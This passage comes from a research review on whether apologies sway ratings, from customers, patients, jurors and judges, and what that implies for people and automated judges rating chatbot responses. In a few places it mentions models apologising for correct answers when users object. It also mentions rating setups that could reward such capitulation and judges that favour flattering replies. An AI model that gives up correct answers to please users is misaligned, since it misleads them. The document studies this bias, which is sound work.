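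The value of an apology also depends on what the company could say instead. *Why You Should Say Thank You and Not Sorry After Most Service Failures* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that thanking customers, for example for their patience, often worked better than apologising. This advantage disappeared when the company dealt with a potential failure in advance, and after a severe failure it appeared only if the company also made up for the loss. Customers with more narcissistic tendencies responded more strongly to thanks. When a user corrects a chatbot, the natural alternative to "I'm sorry" is often "Thank you for pointing that out", so even an apology that works better than saying nothing might work less well than thanks.

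### How complainants judge fairness

Companies that apologise often also give a refund or send a helpful member of staff, and customers judge the response as a whole. Gelbrich and Roschk (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses*, combined 87 studies with 28,826 participants to see how the parts of a response relate to satisfaction. They distinguish three kinds of perceived fairness, which researchers call justice. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, such as whether a refund makes up for a cancelled flight. Interactional justice concerns how politely and openly the staff treated the customer. Procedural justice concerns the process, including how easy it was to complain and how long an answer took.

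The table gives average correlations between what a company did and how customers responded. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the company did | Fair outcome | Fair treatment | Fair process | Satisfaction with the handling | Intention to stay a customer |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gave compensation (apologies included) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
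| Had friendly, attentive staff | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Had quick, easy procedures | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

All of these are statistically significant except the 0.14 between friendly staff and a fair process.

The first row doesn't isolate the effect of an apology, because Gelbrich and Roschk count apologies as a form of compensation. They reason that a bad experience can make someone lose face or self-esteem, and that an apology restores some of it. This is sensible, but it puts "we're sorry" in the same category as a full refund, and refunds may account for most of the 0.35. Their description of good staff behaviour also includes showing regret, so the second row may include some apologetic behaviour. They say earlier research consistently finds that apologies increase satisfaction, but add that a complainant who expects money and gets only an apology may feel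 mocked, which is similar to the reaction to apologetic low offers.

Their results on fairness are more relevant to rating programmes. The three kinds of fairness correlate with one another at 0.60 to 0.61, higher than any figure in the table. Gelbrich and Roschk suggest that customers may be unable to tell them apart, and give halo effects as one possible reason. A customer who is pleased with the refund might also think the staff were more polite. The correlation of 0.45 between compensation and fair treatment fits this explanation, especially as researchers set the company's response themselves in most of the studies.

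A customer may reasonably see a generous refund as considerate, so a halo effect isn't the only explanation. Either way, people asked for separate scores may not judge each quality separately. A programme that gives tone its own scale, so that apologies count there and not under accuracy, still needs to check whether apologies change the accuracy scores.

Roschk and Kaiser (2012), in *The nature of an apology*, studied apologies on their own, varying how the company delivered them. More empathic and more intense apologies raised satisfaction, and late ones lowered it. Empathy had the largest effect, followed by intensity and then timing. Empathy mattered more when the process had gone wrong, as with slow service, than when the customer had not got what they paid for. They conclude that satisfaction depends on how well a company apologises rather than on whether it apologises.

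For failures of process, an apology had a similar overall effect to compensation, which Roschk and Kaiser put at 1.02 standard deviations across both types of failure. An effect that large would make the average person who received compensation more satisfied than about 85% of those who didn't. Roschk and Kaiser caution that compensation probably has a smaller effect after process failures than this average suggests, so an apology may compare even better there.

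That is several times the size of the differences in the food delivery survey, where the effect was also in the opposite direction. Research methods may explain part of the gap. Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova (2020), in *Customers' emotions in service failure and recovery*, analysed 450 correlations between customers' emotions and other responses to service failures. The correlations were about 0.07 larger in experiments than in field surveys, and about 0.14 larger in student samples than in others. The researchers did not test apologies separately.

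Artificial settings don't always exaggerate the effect of an apology, though. Gelbrich and Roschk found that fair treatment was linked to satisfaction with complaint handling in surveys (a path coefficient of 0.20) but not in experiments. The experiments all used written scenarios, and they suspect that participants skim these and remember the size of a refund better than the tone of the staff. An apology might therefore have too little influence in a scenario that also mentions money, and too much in one where nothing else stands out. People can also misjudge how much they would value a real apology.

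### Ratings compared with later behaviour

Apologies may change customers' ratings more than their spending. Changing a rating is free, while another ride costs money and depends on whether the customer needs one and what the alternatives charge. People also often give ratings soon after an apology, but spending accumulates over weeks in which they may forget the apology. Halperin and colleagues suggest that one reason an apology worked so much better on eBay than at Uber is that changing a rating costs little, though they call this explanation speculative.

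The experiments also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern.

| | eBay seller | Uber | Food delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the customer already registered a failure? | Yes, in a bad rating | Not always | Often not |
| What did the company say? | An apology, an explanation and a request | Regret, sometimes with blame or a promise | An apology for lateness |
| What was the comparison? | An offer of money | No message | No apology |
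| What did researchers measure? | Withdrawal of the rating | Spending over 84 days | Survey ratings, and orders over 90 days |
| What happened after the apology? | 44.8% withdrew, against 21.1% offered money | No clear change in the first week, then a slight decline | Both ratings and repeat orders fell |

The eBay seller asked for a particular response and made it easy to give, while Uber didn't ask for anything and most riders never opened the email. The eBay customers had also already complained, and Jenkins and colleagues find that apologies help when they follow a complaint. Any of these differences might explain the gap between the two results, even if ratings are no easier to change than spending. Uber's researchers did not report how riders rated the company after the emails, so an apology could have pleased riders without changing how much they spent.

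The food delivery experiment is the most useful here because it measured both ratings and repeat orders after the same apology, and the apology lowered both. The odds of ordering again were about 1.25 times as high without the apology as with it. A standard conversion puts that difference at roughly 0.12 standard deviations, about half the size of the drop in ratings.

The comparison weakly suggests that apologies affect ratings more than repeat orders. The 95% range for repeat orders is about 0.03 to 0.22, and the ratings estimate is even more uncertain because there were only 440 survey responses. People who answered the survey may also have differed from those who didn't.

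People who rate AI responses, like those who left the eBay ratings, lose nothing by being generous, so Uber's result is weak evidence that apologies would leave their ratings unchanged. The delivery results suggest that an apology may raise or lower ratings depending on whether the rater had already noticed the mistake.

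## What apologies do to the judgments of patients, claimants and jurors

A doctor who tells a patient "I'm sorry this happened" offers sympathy, but if the doctor adds "I gave you the wrong dose", that admits fault, and in many American states the patient could use the admission in court. Because of this difference, researchers on medical errors and injury claims have often tested statements of sympathy and full apologies separately. They have also asked people for several judgments at once, such as whether they trust the person who apologised, what they think of that person's conduct and whether they would sue.

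### How patients rate a doctor who admits an error

For *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*, Mazor, Simon and colleagues (2004) sent questionnaires to 1,500 adult members of a New England health plan. Each questionnaire described a medical error, its outcome and a conversation between the doctor and the patient. The doctor had either failed to check for a penicillin allergy or monitored an epilepsy drug inadequately, and the outcome was either life-threatening or less serious. In half of the eight versions, the doctor accepted responsibility and apologised. In the other half, the doctor expressed regret but didn't accept responsibility or apologise. The researchers called these conversations "full disclosure" and "nondisclosure", but the "nondisclosure" conversation is close to a statement of sympathy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a doctor says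 nothing.

Full disclosure increased trust and satisfaction, improved people's emotional reactions and made them less likely to say they would change doctor. It had much less effect on legal action. Full disclosure made people less likely to say they would seek legal advice in only one of the four cases, the missed allergy with a serious outcome. In the others, a high percentage would have sought advice even after a full apology. The experiment had 958 respondents, according to AHRQ's *Doctors' disclosure of medical errors improves patient satisfaction*, a summary from the US health research agency that helped fund the study. With about 120 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on legal action.

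Mazor's group then replaced the written conversations with videos. In *Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2006), 407 health plan members each watched one version. The versions differed in the disclosure, the severity of the outcome, whether the patient already had a good relationship with the doctor, and whether the doctor offered to waive the costs. Nondisclosure again reduced trust and satisfaction and made people more likely to want a new doctor.

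In an experiment that Wu and colleagues reported in 2009, 200 adults watched actors portray a doctor who gave a full apology, a partial one or none after a medical error. KevinMD (2009), a medical blog, describes the three cases: a year's delay in noticing a suspicious mammogram, a tenfold overdose of chemotherapy, and a surgeon who was slow to answer pages about a child who then needed emergency surgery. Participants gave much higher ratings to doctors who apologised and were more willing to refer other patients to them, but were no less inclined to sue. Adams (2009), in *Apologizing for medical errors may not stop you from being sued*, adds that participants also had more trust in doctors who apologised and accepted responsibility.

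According to Medical Xpress' *Patient perception is vital when reporting medical errors* (2009), viewers' impressions of what the doctor had said mattered more than the doctor's actual words. This is hard to interpret because hearing an apology may have made viewers like the doctor, but viewers who already liked the doctor may also have remembered a vague remark as an apology. Asking raters whether an AI response contained an apology, and then comparing their scores, would create the same problem.

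These experiments provide little evidence on whether an apology changes what people think of the medical care itself. Mazor and colleagues measured trust, satisfaction, emotional reactions and what patients would do next. Satisfaction is the closest of these to a judgment of the care, but a patient could be satisfied with the conversation and still think that missing the allergy was inexcusable.

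### Sympathy and responsibility after an accident

Experiments on legal settlements are more informative here because participants answered separate questions about the accident, the person who caused it and the compensation. *Apologies and Law* (Robbennolt, 2024) reviews research on apologies across areas of law. In 2003, Robbennolt reported two of her own experiments, which compared no apology, a statement of sympathy and a full apology.

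In the first, 145 staff members at a university imagined being a pedestrian hit by a cyclist from the neighbourhood. They had a broken arm that needed surgery, and the cyclist offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. All participants read that the cyclist had been going fast and reaching for a water bottle. In one version, the cyclist was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. In another, the cyclist was sorry, took all the blame, and admitted to riding too fast without looking. Since participants already knew most of this, the full apology gave them little new information about the accident.

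The table shows the results for the three groups that heard nothing about the legal status of apologies. The ratings are averages on five-point scales.

| | No apology | Statement of sympathy | Full apology |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Would accept the offer | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| Would reject the offer | 43% | 25% | 14% |
| The cyclist was responsible | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.50 |
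| The cyclist behaved badly | 4.05 | 3.85 | 3.10 |
| The cyclist is a moral person | 2.65 | 2.70 | 3.86 |
| The cyclist will be careful in future | 3.50 | 3.30 | 4.18 |
| The offer makes up for the injury | 2.52 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The apology made no difference to how responsible people thought the cyclist was. But after a full apology, they rated the same riding about one point less bad and the same money about one point better as compensation. This looks a lot like a halo effect, and it is the best evidence in this literature that an apology can change ratings of something it left unchanged. Another, more reasonable explanation is that some people may have counted the apology as part of the cyclist's conduct, and that money with an admission of fault may make up for more than money alone.

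The statement of sympathy produced none of these benefits. Its main effect was to leave people unsure what to do about the offer.

The percentages for accepting the offer are less reliable than they look, because they come from small groups. The offer was accepted by 11 of 21 people with no apology, 7 of 20 with sympathy and 16 of 22 with a full apology. When she compared acceptances with rejections, the difference between a full apology and none fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). In her second experiment, which had 361 participants, apologies had no significant effect on whether people would accept, but most of the ratings changed much as before. A full apology again improved people's opinion of the cyclist's character and conduct and made them more positive about the offer. Even in an imagined dispute, apologies changed people's ratings more easily than their decisions.

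### When sympathy helps and when it backfires

The second experiment also varied the injury and the evidence of fault. For some participants, the injuries in the scenario were only a slight concussion, scratches and bruises. In the version with weaker evidence, the pedestrian had not been paying attention, and one witness thought the cyclist was going a little too fast.

When the cyclist was clearly at fault, people thought a statement of sympathy was no more adequate as an apology than silence. They also felt less sympathy for a cyclist who made such a statement, and expected that cyclist to be less careful in future. When the evidence was weaker, they thought a statement of sympathy was more adequate than silence and judged the cyclist's conduct less harshly.

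The effect of sympathy depended in a similar way on how severe the injury was. After a serious injury, people who received only sympathy held the cyclist more responsible than people who received no apology, and thought the same offer was less likely to make up for the injury. After a minor injury, sympathy didn't affect either judgment, and people thought it was a better apology than saying nothing.

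A likely explanation is that people compare the apology with what they think the other person owes them. Expressing sympathy without accepting blame is natural when nobody knows who caused an accident, but it can seem evasive when everyone knows. With so many ratings and combinations of conditions, though, some of these few differences may be due to chance.

Later research supports the broad distinction between sympathy and responsibility. *Action after Adverse Events in Healthcare*, a 2020 review, includes a survey of 934 hospital patients and relatives in China, whose acceptance of a full apology differed greatly from their acceptance of a partial one. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, also a 2020 review, draws three themes from eight studies of patients, who want information, sincere regret and a promise of improvement. A statement of sympathy can show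 regret, but it doesn't explain the error or promise to prevent another.

Doctors seem to find saying sorry easier than admitting an error. In the 2025 study *Error disclosure*, 102 doctors in training recorded what they would tell patients in three invented cases. About 90% apologised in at least one case, but only 65% ever admitted that an error had occurred.

### Apologies that can't be used in court

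Robbennolt's experiments also tested whether people discount an apology that carries no legal risk. Participants learned from a neighbour who was a lawyer whether the cyclist's apology could be used as evidence. Some were told it could and others that it could not. The lawyer had told the cyclist the same thing before the apology.

Participants understood the difference and thought the cyclist was less likely to have apologised to avoid a lawsuit when the apology could be used in court. But the rule had no significant effect on how sincere or adequate they found the apology, what they thought of the cyclist or whether they would settle.

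This result is hard to explain with the signalling model behind the Uber experiment, in which an apology gives the customer no information if the company loses nothing by making it. One explanation is that people tend to attribute behaviour to character rather than circumstances, so an apology makes the cyclist seem decent even if apologising carried no legal risk. People may also have been less suspicious because the apology came from a neighbour straight after the accident and the offer was fairly reasonable. They might be more sceptical of a company that apologised months later and offered less. Still, the result suggests that raters could respond to a chatbot's apology even if they know it has nothing to lose by apologising.

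In a later experiment, Robbennolt (2006, *Apologies and Settlement Levers*) studied the amounts that guide a claimant's bargaining, such as the lowest offer they would accept. Apologies changed these amounts in ways that made a settlement more likely, though the type of apology and the facts of the case also mattered. According to a University of Illinois summary of her research with more than 550 people, apologies generally reduced how much money they asked for.

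### Jurors who liked the doctor and awarded more money

An admission can also count against the person who makes it. Bornstein, Rung and Miller (2002), in *The effects of defendant remorse on mock juror decisions*, asked people to decide how much compensation a doctor should pay in a malpractice case. Depending on the version of the case, the doctor expressed remorse both at the time of the incident and at the trial, expressed it only at the trial, showed a clear lack of remorse at the trial, or never mentioned remorse.

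People awarded the most money when the doctor had expressed remorse at the time of the incident. This was true whether the patient had died and the spouse was suing, or the patient had survived and was suing. Among surviving patients, the effect was larger for those with relatively severe injuries.

In the first experiment, remorse improved the jurors' overall opinion of the doctor, and in the second they believed that a remorseful doctor had suffered more, so they were not simply hostile to remorseful doctors. They may have taken early remorse as a sign that the doctor knew something had gone wrong, and remorse first shown at the trial as a possible tactic. This is a guess, because Bornstein and his co-authors didn't vary whether the doctor explicitly admitted fault.

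Raters could react in the same way. An apology might raise their scores for tone, because they think the response treats the user better, and lower their scores for accuracy, because it convinces them that the earlier answer was wrong. The lower accuracy scores would be fair if the model had made a mistake, but not if it had apologised for a correct answer, as models often do when users object.

### Malpractice claims after apology laws

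Many American states have passed apology laws, which prevent patients from using certain apologies as evidence against a doctor. Supporters hoped that doctors would apologise more and that patients would then be less angry and less likely to sue. Because states passed these laws at different times, economists can compare how claims changed in states with and without a new law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that claims in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

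Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, analyzed 225,319 malpractice payments from a national database. By January 2009, 36 states had an apology law, all but one dating from 1999 or later.

The number of paid claims rose by about 14% to 15% under the laws, possibly because claims were settled faster. The database records a claim only after someone has paid it, so faster settlements would increase the count even if patients made no more claims. Ho and Liu found two patterns that support this explanation. The increase came mainly from recent incidents, where faster settlement would affect the count most. For insignificant injuries, which usually settle quickly, the number of claims fell by 16% to 18%.

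Among cases resolved before 2009, those with the most severe injuries settled 19% to 20% faster in states with apology laws, and the average payment was $58,000 to $73,000 lower. *What's an Apology Worth?*, a companion paper by Ho and Liu, estimates that an apology reduces the average payment by $32,000.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *Sorry Is Never Enough*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used eight years of records from a large malpractice insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty, only some of whom regularly performed surgery. Unlike the public database, these records included claims that never became lawsuits.

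For surgeons, apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. Other doctors became more likely to face a lawsuit, and their average payments rose. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports that the number of claims against these other doctors did not change, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit. It also reports that about 4% of roughly 9,000 doctors, including the surgeons, faced a claim over the eight years. That is only about 360 doctors, so the 46% may be quite imprecise.

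McMichael and his co-authors attribute the difference to what patients already know. Surgical patients are more likely to be aware of the risks. Someone whose doctor misread a test may not know that anything went wrong until the doctor apologises. The food delivery customers who became less satisfied after an apology may have reacted for the same reason.

The two sets of results partly conflict, since payments fell in one and rose in the other. The insurer's records are more complete but cover only one specialty. Ho and Liu's data cover the whole country but omit open claims and claims that ended without payment, so they don't directly measure how many patients decided not to sue.

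### Why apology laws are a poor test of apologies

Neither group of researchers observed any apologies. Ho and Liu assume that the laws made doctors apologise more often. Vanderbilt University (2017), in its account of the work by McMichael and his colleagues, acknowledges that they had no way of knowing how many doctors had apologised. A law's effect on lawsuits combines several things:

$$\text{effect of law} = (\text{rise in share of doctors who apologise}) \times (\text{effect of an apology}) + \text{other effects of law}$$

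If a law increased the share of doctors who apologise from 50% to 60%, and an apology reduced the chance of a lawsuit by 20 percentage points, the law would reduce the overall chance by only two points, assuming it had no other effects. Unopened emails diluted the measured effect in the Uber experiment in the same way, but there the researchers knew how many people had opened them.

Some hospitals may have had little room to apologize more. Ho and Liu cite an earlier survey of hospital risk managers in which 68% said they would include an apology when responding to a mistake, but only 33% would accept responsibility. A law could therefore make expressions of sympathy more common without producing many more full apologies. Many of the laws protect only expressions of sympathy, which did little for the cyclist. Ho and Liu found no significant difference between these laws and ones that also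 protect admissions of fault, but the boundary between the two kinds is unclear. One article they cite counts eight states with the broader protection, and another counts five.

The other effects could go in either direction. A patient who can't use an apology as evidence may expect to win less and settle for less, even if the doctor would have apologised without the law. Patients may also take apologies less seriously once doctors can make them safely. Ho and Liu add that doctors might take less care if they expect milder consequences for poor performance.

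Apology laws may also affect medical treatment. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) examined more than 1.6 million hospital stays by heart attack patients and found that the laws led to longer stays. McMichael interprets this as a sign that doctors were practising more defensively. He also suspects that the laws encourage doctors untrained in apologising to give ineffective apologies that alert patients to malpractice. His data can't rule out that better apologies might have a different effect.

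Studies of hospitals that disclose their errors come closer to measuring what patients hear. *Recognition of medical error*, a 2025 review, describes research by Painter and colleagues covering almost 1.6 million patients, 15,028 disclosures of serious events and 1,302 malpractice claims. Disclosure was not associated with an overall increase in claims, but telling a patient about an event is not the same as apologising for it.

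Ho and Liu also note that after the University of Michigan introduced a programme of apology and disclosure, payments per case fell by 47% and the time to settlement fell from 20 months to six. They caution that hospitals choose to start such programmes, often under a charismatic administrator, and may change other things at the same time.

### Applying these results to raters

The experiments with the cyclist suggest that a rating programme should distinguish expressing sympathy from accepting responsibility. Suppose a chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a visa appointment, and the user points this out. "I'm sorry for any inconvenience" only expresses sympathy, and because the error is obvious, it may not raise the rating and could even lower it. "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong date" accepts responsibility and is more likely to raise it. The sympathetic reply may be rated higher if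 the rater can't tell whether the first date was wrong. If a programme labelled both replies as apologies, it could miss that one raised ratings while the other lowered them.

The severity of the mistake should also matter. A misspelled name is a minor harm, more like the pedestrian's scratches, while a missed visa appointment is a serious one, more like the broken arm. Raters who see mostly small mistakes may respond well to sympathy that would annoy someone who missed a flight because of a mistake. No one in these experiments was rating a chatbot, so a programme would need to test these predictions on its own raters.

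People's answers about imagined situations may also be poor predictors of what they do in real ones. Mazor and colleagues say they couldn't determine whether their respondents would react the same way to a real error. This is a serious weakness for predicting lawsuits, because suing takes time and money and an injured patient may need compensation however sincere the doctor is. It matters less for predicting ratings. A rater usually scores a response to someone else's problem and has nothing personal at stake, which is much like filling in Mazor's questionnaire. The trust and satisfaction scores may therefore predict raters' behaviour better than the malpractice claims do. They are a weaker guide to whether real users would go back to the same model after losing money or time to a wrong answer.

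## How a rater's position differs from a customer's or a patient's

A contractor who rates a chatbot's reply to someone who missed a flight is judging an apology for someone else's problem. The contractor is also paid to judge, often has a second reply to compare with the first, and may have read dozens of machine-written apologies that morning. Each of these differences could make the effect of an apology larger or smaller than in studies of customers and patients.

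### Onlookers are harder to please

An apology works partly by reducing anger, so it should have less effect on a rater who was never angry. But a rater, like any onlooker, is under no pressure to accept the apology, and so is free to judge whether it is a good one.

*Target and Observer Differences in the Acceptance of Questionable Apologies* (Risen and Gilovich, 2007) tested the second idea. An accomplice of the experimenters offended one participant while another watched. The accomplice then apologised unprompted, apologised after someone demanded it, or didn't apologise.

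Scientific American's *The Sorriest Animal* describes two of the experiments. In one, students joined an online discussion, and the experimenter asked one of them whether the United States was doing all it could to give gay citizens equal rights. When the student said no, an accomplice told them to move to Australia or Canada and stop being "such an ungrateful baby". The insulted students thought equally well of the accomplice whether the accomplice apologized unprompted or had to be told to. Onlookers thought worse of the accomplice who had to be told, and recommended lower pay. Both groups were angriest when the accomplice didn't apologize.

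In the other experiment, the accomplice gave a participant muddled instructions for building a toy and took a phone call in the middle, which cost the participant money. These participants again forgave the accomplice equally after either kind of apology. But this time onlookers judged the accomplice more harshly after a prompted apology than after none. Risen and Gilovich suggest that onlookers may have given the accomplice the benefit of the doubt at first, because the call could have been an emergency, until the apology made clear that the accomplice was to blame.

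Many chatbot apologies follow a user's objection, so a rater who reads the conversation may see the apology as prompted and give it little credit. If the rater can't tell whether the first answer was wrong, the apology could even lower the rating. Users usually complain about the answer rather than demand an apology, though, so the comparison with demanded apologies is inexact.

Later research supports the finding about onlookers better than the one about injured people. Hashimoto and Karasawa (2016), in *When and by Whom Are Apologies Considered?*, asked 116 Japanese students to imagine that someone had bumped into and injured a classmate, or had not done their share of group work. The students took the position of either the victim or an observer. The offender was either close to them or not, and apologized either sincerely or more grudgingly. The table shows how forgiving the students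 were on a seven-point scale.

| Position | Insincere apology | Sincere apology | Difference |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Observer, not close to the offender | 4.27 | 5.19 | 0.92 |
| Observer, close to the offender | 3.95 | 5.16 | 1.21 |
| Victim, not close to the offender | 3.57 | 5.21 | 1.64 |
| Victim, close to the offender | 4.11 | 4.53 | 0.42 |

Observers cared about sincerity in both cases. Victims overlooked it only when they were close to the offender, and the difference of 0.42 in that case could easily be due to chance. Most users aren't close to a chatbot, so they may care as much about the sincerity of its apologies as observers do.

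Jehle, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *How Voluntariness of Apologies Affects Actual and Hypothetical Victims' Perceptions*, contradict Risen and Gilovich more directly. They had an accomplice insult participants and found that any apology improved participants' view of the offender and reduced the punishment they recommended. But the insulted participants distinguished between voluntary and coerced apologies, while people who only read about the insult and imagined being the victim did not.

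Risen and Gilovich found that people who have been wronged accept poor apologies partly because they want others to think well of them. Users who rate a response in private have little need to look forgiving, so they may be less lenient than the study's participants were.

Onlookers can still respond to apologies. Hashimoto and Karasawa cite a study by Green, Burnette and Davis (2008) in which people recalled real offences, and third parties' forgiveness depended more on the apology than victims' forgiveness did. But those third parties were close to the victim, while a contractor who rates AI responses usually knows nothing about the user.

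### Imagining the apology

A contractor can also judge a reply by imagining how it would feel to receive it, and more or less has to when asked "Which response would the user prefer?" People seem to be bad at predicting such feelings. In *How Important Is an Apology to You?*, De Cremer, Pillutla and Reinders Folmer (2011) gave participants €10 to keep or hand to a partner. The sum tripled to €30 if they handed it over, but the partner returned only €5. Some participants then received an apology, while others imagined receiving one. Those who imagined it valued it more. Across three experiments, people who imagined an apology also behaved more trustingly than people who received one.

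People make the opposite mistake about denials. In two experiments reported in *We Can't Go on Together with Suspicious Minds*, Reinders Folmer, De Cremer and colleagues (2020) found that people who received a denial after a possible offence were less suspicious and more trusting than people who imagined receiving one. Together, the two papers suggest that the real difference between apologising and denying is smaller than people expect.

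When a user wrongly challenges a correct answer, one reply might apologise and another might politely stand by the answer. A contractor who imagines being the user may overestimate both how much the apology would please them and how much the firm reply would annoy them. Training on the contractor's choice would then favour giving way, even though users would not have minded the firm reply much. This is only a prediction, because the experiments concerned betrayed trust rather than disputed facts.

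Research on forgiveness weakly supports the idea that written scenarios distort people's reactions. In *The Road to Forgiveness*, Fehr, Gelfand and Nag (2010) combined 175 studies, with 26,006 participants in total. They found preliminary evidence that what victims think about an offence is more closely linked to forgiveness in studies that use scenarios than in studies of remembered offences, and that the reverse is true of what victims feel.

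Most of the medical and legal experiments asked people to imagine being the patient or the pedestrian. Their results may therefore exaggerate how much real users value an apology, but they may be about right for contractors, who also have to guess how the user would feel.

### People who judge for a living

Judges are probably the closest older parallel to contractors who rate AI responses, because they too are paid to assess apologies made to other people. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (*Contrition in the Courtroom*, 2013) gave hypothetical cases to 996 judges in six experiments. In each experiment, half the judges read a version with an apology and half read one without.

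In one case, a man had lost fingers to a defective handsaw, and the manufacturer had already accepted liability. Federal judges suggested a fair sum for pain and suffering. Their median figure was $212,500 when the chief executive said nothing and $300,000 when he gave the man a full apology. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the apology helped the company. Lawyers who predicted the judges' figures expected the apology to lower them.

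Apologies helped somewhat more in criminal cases. A defendant who had threatened a judge received an average of 1.53 years in prison if he apologised and 1.92 if he didn't. A robber's apology reduced his average sentence from 33.4 months to 31.7. But in a traffic case, the apology made things worse for the driver.

An apology can improve a professional's opinion of someone without much changing the professional's decision. Rachlinski and colleagues describe research by Robbennolt and Lawless in which bankruptcy judges approved a couple's repayment plan 41% of the time with an apology and 34% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Research: Bankruptcy judges influenced by apologies*, the judges saw debtors who apologised as more remorseful and expected them to manage their money more carefully. The people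 running a rating programme might hope for something similar from their contractors, with an apology affecting the score for tone but not the score for accuracy.

I expect contractors to fall somewhere between judges and ordinary adults. Like judges, they haven't been harmed and often have no reason to be angry, which are two of the reasons Rachlinski and colleagues suggest for the judges' resistance. Another suggested reason, suspicion of the person apologising, applies less well to contractors, because a defendant may be hoping for a shorter sentence and a chatbot has no such motive. Contractors also lack judges' years of legal training and may have had only an hour of instructions.

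### Many apologies, all from machines

Rachlinski and colleagues also suggest that judges become jaded from hearing so many apologies, but their data give this little support. If repetition had hardened the judges, new judges should have responded more than experienced ones to an apology from a man who had threatened a judge. The apology reduced the average sentence by 19% among new judges, 25% among judges in Ohio and 27% among judges in Canada. Among the more experienced judges, years on the bench made no significant difference to the effect of the apology. This is not a strong test, because there were only 75 new judges and they had probably heard plenty of apologies as lawyers.

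There is better evidence that people value an apology less when apologies become common. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) cite research by Okimoto and others (2015) in which frequent apologies made people expect them more and find them less satisfying. At Uber, repeated apologies without a coupon had no measurable effect on spending.

Despite Okimoto's result, the apology effect may not shrink over a shift. If raters give less credit for an apology but come to expect it, they may mark down responses without one, and the gap in ratings could stay the same or even grow. The robbery case hints at this, though each group had only about 40 judges. When the victim told the court that she wanted an apology, 32% of judges went above the recommended sentence if the robber stayed silent, compared with 18% if he apologised.

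Apologies in courts and public life are also a poor guide to how raters react, because a contractor can read the same opening sentence dozens of times in a shift. A rater might get tired of it within an hour or stop noticing it.

Raters may not dismiss an apology as empty just because they know it comes from a machine. Szanton and colleagues cite an experiment in which young children accepted a robot's apology more readily than a person's.

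### Two responses side by side

Customers and patients normally see only one response. A rater doing a pairwise comparison sees two, and this can reverse people's preferences. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary offered more. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number.

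Raters can notice and judge an apology in a single response, but accuracy is often hard to judge without a comparison. For example, a rater may see nothing wrong with a closing time of five o'clock until another response says six. When two responses disagree about the facts, comparing them may therefore draw attention to accuracy and make the apology matter less.

If two responses are the same except for an apology, the apology should matter more when raters compare them side by side than when they score each one separately. Suppose an apology makes a response seem 0.1 points better on a five-point scale that allows only whole numbers. If raters' impressions are spread evenly between those numbers, the apology raises the score by a full point 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average rises by only 0.1. But if the same rater sees both versions together and has to choose,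 the apology may be the only difference between them, and the rater could choose the apologetic version nearly every time.

Automated judges, language models used in place of human raters, show this pattern. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examined models that judge recorded speech. One judge gave about 85% of recordings the same score with and without added silence, yet it preferred the version with silence in only about 7% of direct comparisons. Another gave louder recordings the same average score as the originals but chose the louder version 59% of the time.

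*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found something similar for text. The researchers told automated judges to consider only how well a response followed its instructions. The judges still favoured assertive, long-winded and flattering responses when comparing pairs, but these features affected them less when they scored each response separately. An apology to a user who has complained resembles flattery, though an apology doesn't always flatter.

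Pairwise comparison still has advantages. In *MENLO* (2025), language models graded the quality of responses in 47 languages. They identified the preferred response more accurately when they saw both together than when they saw one at a time, even if the single-response version came with three graded examples. So the same method can make judgments both more accurate overall and more sensitive to features that shouldn't count.

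These results come from machines, and people may not behave the same way. *Compare without Despair* (2024) tested whether human raters kept preferring the same model when they saw different pairs of outputs from it and a rival. When the two models' outputs were hardest to tell apart, most sets of ratings were inconsistent. The experiment didn't involve apologies, but a rater with no firm preference has little to outweigh a small courtesy, so I expect the apology effect to be largest in these close comparisons.

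### Three kinds of rater

Among the different kinds of rater, a user who rates their own conversation is most like a customer. The wrong answer may have caused them problems, and they received the apology rather than imagining it. The eBay and food delivery results apply best here, so the effect of an apology should depend heavily on whether the user had already noticed the mistake. Experiments that ask people to imagine an apology probably overstate how much this user will value one.

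A contractor who reads someone else's conversation is more like Risen and Gilovich's onlookers or a judge. This rater should give little credit for a rote apology. If it isn't clear that the model was wrong, the rater may also mark down an apology that the user had to extract. But if the instructions ask the contractor to predict what the user would like, the contractor becomes more like the people who imagined an apology in the €10 experiment, and may give the apology too much credit.

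The third kind of rater is a contractor who talks to the model and then rates it. The model apologizes to this person, but a wrong closing time doesn't harm them because they were never going to the museum. Their position is probably closest to that of the wronged participants in laboratory experiments, such as the ones who lost a little money on the toy. Those participants had little at stake, and an apology still improved their opinion of the person who made it. The comparison is weaker for a contractor whose job is to provoke mistakes, since that person may be pleased when the model makes one.

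If a programme pools these ratings, the average will depend partly on its mix of raters. The table shows how each feature of a rater's position should change the apology effect, compared with a customer or patient who receives a single apology from a person.

| Feature of the rater's position | Expected change in the apology effect | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was not harmed | Smaller for rote or prompted apologies, and possibly negative when fault is unclear; less change for sincere ones | Moderate: Risen and Gilovich and Hashimoto and Karasawa agree about onlookers, but findings on injured people conflict |
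| Imagines being the user | Larger | Moderate: three experiments on apologies, with the opposite error for denials |
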